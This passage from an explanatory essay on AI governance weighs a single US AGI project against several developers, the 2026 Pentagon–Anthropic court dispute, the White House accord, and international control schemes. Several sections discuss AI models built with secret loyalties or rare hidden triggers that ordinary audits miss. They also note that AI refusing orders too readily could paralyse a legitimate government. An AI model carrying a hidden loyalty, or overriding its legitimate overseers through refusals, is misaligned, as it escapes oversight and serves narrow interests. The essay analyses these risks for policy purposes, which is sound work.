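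A president is best placed to demand AI systems that are openly loyal to the president, while a developer's staff are best placed to build in a secret loyalty to themselves or someone else. Either could try to restrict access to advanced AI, but that would be easiest in a secret national project with no competitors.

### One national project or several developers

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging the leading Western developers into one project with letting several compete. A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove any benefits of competition, such as the reasons rivals have to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research. Regulation might slow the companies down without a merger.

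Merging American AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling the country's chips might widen its lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response or blockade Taiwan, and a large bureaucracy might be slow to innovate. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause when it mattered most.

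A single project would give spies fewer systems to break into and could count on the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier. Forethought thinks a merger might do more to stop less capable thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

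A merger's effect on checks and balances is clearer. It removes competitors that have both the expertise to discover a hidden loyalty and a reason to expose it. It also removes the commercial pressure to sell the best models, which makes exclusive access easier to keep. Finally, it ties the project more tightly to the White House, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five.

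Forethought guesses that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power in this way, and adds that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they acknowledge is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could reasonably prefer one.

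Several developers also create more places for a plot to start. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a serious plot, and a plot inside a single project succeeds half the time, the risk of a successful coup with one developer is 5 percent. With three developers, the chance of at least one plot is 27 percent, so competition makes the country safer only if it cuts the chance of success below about 18 percent. Rivals with comparable AI could plausibly do that if they learned of the plot in time. They would be much less help if an intelligence explosion had already put one developer far ahead.

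### Whether a democracy can bind itself

Supporters of an American lead can reply that democracies already control militaries strong enough to overthrow them. The American armed forces obey elected civilians, officers swear to support the Constitution, Congress controls military funding, and courts can overrule the president. The United States could write similar rules for superintelligence before anyone builds it, while the people subject to those rules still depend on voters and officials. A company's chief executive faces fewer such constraints than a president, so a public project might be safer than a private one.

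This is a serious argument, because American institutions have survived many ambitious leaders. But they did so with the help of many people who were willing to enforce the rules, and AI might make those people unnecessary. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Safeguards therefore have to work even when the people in charge don't want them to.

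Dividing control would keep any one group from holding all the power. Forethought suggests one design in which a central project would be limited to the initial training of models and safety tests. It would have to give private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. The law could bar the project from earning money, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But the project would still have the strongest model before anyone else, so outsiders would need to watch it closely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores another option, in which governments would share control of an international project so that no single president could command it.

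Shared access limits how far ahead a small group can get. Forethought proposes that the leading developer sell cheap access to models close to its best. The developer would also have to sell its rivals copies of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Effective computing is raw computing adjusted for better algorithms. If the leader's effective computing grew tenfold every year, its rivals would stay within about a year of it. But each company with a copy gives spies another place to steal one, so sharing models to limit one group's power within the United States could shorten the country's lead over China.

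Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in an AI model, but ordinary tests are a poor way to find them. If one request in a million triggers the hidden behaviour, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would take about three million. A plotter could choose a much rarer trigger. Auditors would do better to examine the training data and the records of who changed the model, but they would need the legal power to demand them.

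Legislators can demand testimony, write safeguards into law and withhold money, but they can't oversee a project they don't know about. Withholding money would also have little effect if the project could fund itself, which is another reason to bar it from earning money.

Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and the most direct way to replace that safeguard would be to build AI systems that also refuse them. Nobody could bribe such a system or threaten its family. However, the law is often unclear in a crisis, and a system that refused too readily could paralyse a legitimate government. Whoever controls the training could also remove the refusals, so this safeguard depends on strict rules about who may change the model.

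### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic went to court over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models. The department had used Claude since March 2025, and that September it insisted on having the models for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon maintained that private suppliers should not dictate how it uses technology it has acquired. Both disputed uses could help someone carry out a coup, since surveillance can identify opponents and autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers needed.

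On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology.

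Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company had no backdoor access to its models in national security systems.

On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block authorised military tasks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not question the company's good intentions.

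The Pentagon's general concern is reasonable. A company that decides what the army's AI will do has a power nobody elected it to hold, and a less scrupulous company could use that power to install a hidden loyalty. But the majority's reasoning could weaken the case for AI that refuses unlawful orders. A government attempting a coup would claim its orders were lawful. If the reason for a refusal doesn't matter, such a government might be able to blacklist any company whose models refused to help.

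The dispute partly supports both sides of the argument over whether a democracy can bind itself. A judge ruled against the president and the defense secretary, and the administration fought the case in court. Yet the dispute was still open almost nine months after it began, which is not unusual for a lawsuit but could be longer than an intelligence explosion lasts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

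Because Anthropic was an independent company, it could object publicly and sue, which a department of a national project could not easily have done. But the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so one company's refusal couldn't prevent either use. Preventing them would require every capable developer to refuse or Congress to pass a law. Replacing a supplier can take time, though. In March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

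### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The one-page accord cannot be enforced in court, though its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

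The accord includes outside audits and some division of authority within each company. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator. The accord's listed dangers include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally. The monitoring also covers alignment, so it might uncover a model's hidden loyalty. A board committee could restrain an engineer or an ordinary chief executive, but a founder with a majority of the votes could replace the board. The accord's controls apply to the companies, not to the president who signed it.

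Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force will coordinate the government's AI efforts rather than work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. American AI development therefore remains divided among several companies.

The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role is due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The force will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces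 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the leaders.

The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it is not a check on either. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton said that Trump had insisted the force ensure American primacy in AI, and that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials who believe this may see domestic safeguards as obstacles. The report could still recommend an independent auditor with legal powers, or a requirement that companies report incidents to Congress as well as the White House. Either would be better evidence of the administration's willingness to limit itself than the accord is.

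### One project, several developers or a foreign winner

A single project might make an American victory more likely but also make a coup at home more likely. Suppose one country will win a decisive lead, and there is an 80 percent chance that a foreign winner would rule without checks. With invented figures for the United States, the total chance of unchecked rule is:

| Arrangement | United States wins | Coup if it wins | Total chance of unchecked rule |
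|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | 70% | 10% | 31% |
| One project with good safeguards | 80% | 15% | 28% |
| One project with poor safeguards | 80% | 25% | 36% |

The merger is worthwhile here only if it keeps the chance of a coup below about 19 percent. If China sped up in response and the American chance of winning stayed at 70 percent, any increase in the risk of a coup would be a pure loss. Forethought expects something close to this, because it doubts that a merger would make an American victory much more likely.

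The table is also based on the assumption that someone gains a decisive lead, which makes foreign domination look more likely than the evidence from 2026 suggests. China would have to overcome American nuclear weapons to rule the United States, but an American president or executive could seize power at home without overcoming them, and might need a lead of only a few months over fellow citizens, most of whom have no frontier AI and no army.

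Abuse by Americans is probably a more likely danger than a foreign winner, though a foreign winner might still be the worst outcome for Americans, who could not resist it through votes or courts. China's leaders also face fewer legal checks at home than an American president does. Competition among several developers would make abuse by Americans harder than a single secret project would, but only while the developers stay close to one another. If one pulled far ahead, the United States would face the dangers of a single project without the safeguards that a planned one might have included.

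## Legitimacy in the eyes of other states

An American who believed the president was misusing a superintelligence could sue, vote or write to Congress. People in Brazil or India would have none of these options, even though a single security system run from Washington would bind their countries too. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage could move international relations from anarchy, in which no government stands above the others, to hierarchy. Other governments would then want to know what right that state had to give them orders.

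Power is legitimate when its holder has a right to it. Strength does not establish that right, because any conqueror has strength. Three grounds are commonly given for such a right: the people subject to the power have consented to it, it produces fair results for them, or they can enforce limits on it. Power could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Consent

Treaties normally bind only the states that join them. India, for example, isn't bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it never joined, considering it discriminatory to let five countries keep nuclear weapons. A single security order couldn't allow that kind of exception, because one country that stayed outside might build the very system the order was meant to prevent. But unanimous consent is almost impossible to get, so the order would almost certainly have to coerce at least one state. Even if each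 of 190 states independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, there would be only about a 15 percent chance that all of them would agree.

Consent also adds little legitimacy if a state gives it under threat. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force. If China accepted Aschenbrenner's deal, it could reasonably say it had done so under threat, even if nobody had threatened it openly.

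Friendlier countries face a milder version of the problem. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power that can't compete for superintelligence allies itself with a superpower and hopes its ally will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. A government could make that bet freely without agreeing to whatever the superpower did next. eva b argues that most middle powers would do better to join together to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence.

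### Fair results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority can be legitimate without consent if people who obey it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves. Every country has reason to avoid an AI catastrophe. If one enforcer could reliably prevent it and countries acting separately could not, even countries that never consented would have reason to obey the enforcer. This is probably the best argument for national primacy.

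Whether an American-led order is fair depends on what one compares it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middle-sized country expects a payoff of 40 from an uncontrolled race, 60 from an American order that kept most of AI's benefits for Americans, and 75 from an order that several governments shared. The American order looks generous compared with the race but not with the shared order. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian think tank, calls for a fair distribution of benefits and globally legitimate decisions as well as protection from AI's risks, so an order that only kept everyone safe would not fully meet its standard.

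The leading country would also be judging its own performance. It could always claim that it had prevented a disaster, and other governments would have no way to check.

### Limits that subjects can enforce

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but he still has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour. Pettit calls this domination, and in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) he applied the idea to relations between states. A weak country is dominated if only a strong neighbour's goodwill keeps it independent.

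An order based on a decisive strategic advantage therefore fails this test even if the leader behaves well. But Pettit accepts some interference. The police can stop a burglar without dominating the public if citizens can sue them, change their rules and dismiss their chief. A security order could likewise have strong powers, as long as the states subject to it could control how it used them.

To accept the leader's dominance as legitimate, other states would need something the leader couldn't easily take away, such as a share of the computing power or control of a part its data centres need. American courts and elections wouldn't be enough, because they make the government accountable to Americans, who might be content to benefit at foreigners' expense. Nuclear weapons might protect China and Russia, but most countries have none.

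Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh treat superintelligence as a problem of constitutional restraint in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024). They write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Deudney had developed a theory of restraint in an earlier book, *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) praised for helping to revive classical political theory. The theory holds that people are unsafe when nobody restrains the violent, and also when a single ruler restrains everyone except himself. A republic tries to avoid both dangers by having its members restrain one another. One of Deudney's main examples is the American union before the Civil War. The states gave up fighting each other but kept their own militias, so the federal government could not easily conquer them.

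In these terms, an unregulated AI race is the first danger and national primacy is the second. The theory suggests dividing control before anyone has godlike powers, because a written constitution would do little to restrain a ruler who already had them. Such a division might still fail. Many weaker AI systems may not add up to a superintelligence in the way that many men with muskets could add up to an army. The American union also broke down in 1861, when some of its members tried to leave.

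Enforcing limits would also be harder if the order relied on AI to make its decisions. If a superintelligence recommended closing a laboratory in Bangalore for reasons no human could follow, India could not tell whether the danger was real or a pretext.

### Reasons to act first and justify it later

Supporters of primacy could reply that an emergency leaves no time to ask for consent. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin without asking the owner, and a state that saw a reckless project about to succeed might have a similar right to stop it. But the hiker has to leave when the storm passes and pay for the damage. The Romans gave dictators great power in emergencies, but normally for no more than six months. The danger from superintelligence would last as long as anyone could build one, and the leader would decide when it was over. The excuse is also weaker for a state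 whose own project made the emergency worse. Even a real emergency would justify only stopping the dangerous project, not keeping most of the benefits of AI or choosing other countries' governments.

Another reply is that order has to exist before anyone can make it fair. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered securing order the first question of politics, because people have to answer it before they can deal with any other. The American occupation of Japan shows that an imposed order can become a fair one. The United States took control in 1945 without Japanese consent, and in 1952 it returned sovereignty to a democratic government. But the United States had selfish reasons to give up control, because it wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union. A state with no rivals would have to give up control mainly on principle. Williams also thought that securing order was not enough, and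 that rulers owed a justification to everyone they coerced.

Supporters can also argue that the alternative is rule by a worse power, or by nobody. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a version of this argument against distributing AI widely. If many people had systems that could improve themselves or create superweapons, preventing destruction would require watching everyone, and the watchers would then hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid. This is a good objection to giving everyone a superintelligence, but not to joint control of one by several governments, which would also keep it out of most people's hands.

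Another problem with the appeal to a worse ruler is that both sides can make it. If fear of Chinese rule gives the United States a right to rule first, then fear of American rule gives China the same right, and both should race.

### The cost of a resented order

Even someone who cares only about security has reason to want other countries to accept the order. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage a bid for dominance, but smaller countries and even the leader's own citizens could also resist. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed secrets to the Soviet Union partly because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. An engineer at an AI company with the same fear might be able to copy a finished model.

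Suppose 30 countries could host a secret AI project, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one secret project that year is then about 26 percent. If resentment raised each country's chance to 3 percent, that chance would rise to about 60 percent. The leader would have to search harder and interfere more often, which could create more resentment.

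The leader would also need foreign help, at least at first. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) writes that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, but countries other than the United States control some of the most important parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government decided it was helping to create a power that would dominate the Netherlands, it could restrict sales of those machines. Countries that rejected American terms could also buy from China or build a rival coalition around it. These threats matter most while the leader still depends on others, so a government that expected to lose its influence would have reason to use it early.

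### What other governments want

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly asked for access to AI and a voice in its rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. A small group of close allies faced few limits, most countries faced caps, and adversaries could buy almost none. The rule put European Union members in different tiers, and the European Commission objected that all of them should be able to buy American chips freely. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wanted to keep a tier system but treat India, Israel and Poland more favourably. It warned that excessive control would cut off American companies from major markets and could endanger the American lead.

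Some governments also want computing power they control themselves. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, suggests reducing this demand by giving other countries useful AI applications. It supports building data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing. Both countries would benefit but would still depend on the United States, which is the kind of relationship Pettit objects to.

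At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, India and China, endorsed a statement calling for open and inclusive AI and for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States and Britain did not sign. In July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, asked that the United Nations be at the centre of AI governance. The UN General Assembly agreed in August to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

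In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. That same month Israel and Qatar joined an American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Their decisions show that some governments will accept American leadership when it offers them something, but not that they would accept a permanent American power to decide who may build advanced AI. The UN's new bodies have no power to stop a dangerous project, so other governments don't yet have a common plan for their own security order.

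### Three ways to share control

A moratorium like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would avoid the question of who should control a superintelligence, at least for a time. Other proposals allow development to continue but try to share control of it.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member states regulate dangerous AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and deny advanced chips to states that might undermine the agreement. Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposes merging a leading developer from each country into one company-like laboratory. Philosopher William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes an international meeting when an intelligence explosion begins.

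| Proposal | Who decides | Who can veto | What might keep the strongest member in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members negotiate standards and put them into their own laws | No formal veto specified, but each state controls its own laws | Its need for allies' chip factories and equipment |
| Joint laboratory | The two governments, under voting rules still to be agreed | Either could probably block work by withholding money or staff | Its rival would have the latest model too |
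| MacAskill's convention | Experts decide when it starts, and the United States probably leads the drafting | Other states can refuse to sign, but may not be able to block American terms | Other states' ability to steal models, cut off supplies or retaliate |

O'Keefe would rely on international inspectors and on members checking one another, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced chips. That would be a severe penalty for most countries, but it would be hard to impose on the United States, which designs the leading chips and has the leading developers. O'Keefe suggests procedures to limit unilateral action by powerful members. He also admits that states may be lenient with their own companies, and even more reluctant to regulate AI they develop themselves.

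Poorer countries would help design the benefits, which could include cash, training, cheap access to models or reserved computing power. O'Keefe warns that a country might take chips or a copy of a model and then break the agreement. Access over the internet would prevent this, because the provider could switch it off. But recipients would then depend on the provider's goodwill, so stronger safeguards against cheating would also leave weaker countries more exposed to domination.

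Goldstein and Salib note that a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the United States and China could both have the best one. But if the two countries developed models separately, neither could trust the other to share its best work. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory with better researchers and more computing power than any competitor, so that a secret national project would struggle to surpass it. The laboratory would adapt one basic model into an American version and a Chinese one. The countries would also divide the computing power for running AI about equally. If the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power and all of it were split equally, the United States would have to give up almost half of what it has. It would then have a strong reason to leave, and could take a copy of the latest model with it.

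The joint laboratory would also leave every other country facing two dominant powers instead of one. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, alongside a global cap on the computing power used in training. A project with many members would need voting rules, and even rules that look fair can favour the strongest member. If the United States had 45 percent of the votes and major decisions required 60 percent, it could block any major decision, though it couldn't pass one alone. Placing data centres in several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have done with atomic plants, would make it harder for a member to leave, but wouldn't stop one from taking a copy of the model.

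MacAskill's convention is mainly meant to start negotiations at the right moment. A panel of experts would use technical tests and economic data to decide when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month at that point. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious.

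By then, governments might take the danger seriously and could use better AI to help them negotiate. The United States would not yet be powerful enough to ignore everyone else. One month is very short for so many treaties, but MacAskill expects planners to do much of the work beforehand. A country with a lead of six months or more could also pause for a month and still be ahead. If the experts acted too late, though, the United States might already have little reason to compromise.

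Other countries would mostly provide input at the convention, and MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say. He compares this with the UN Charter, much of which American officials wrote. He considered giving other countries more power but thought the United States would be less likely to agree. So the convention would have more consent from other states than an imposed order would, but it might do little to give them limits they could enforce.

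The United States could ignore the treaties once it was strong enough. MacAskill says it might keep its promises anyway, and that AI researchers could agree in advance to stop work if it refused to hold the convention. Such a strike would have less effect if AI were already doing most of the research. He also suggests that the treaties could require all further development to happen in an international project. Other countries would then have their own people in the project before the United States could do without them.
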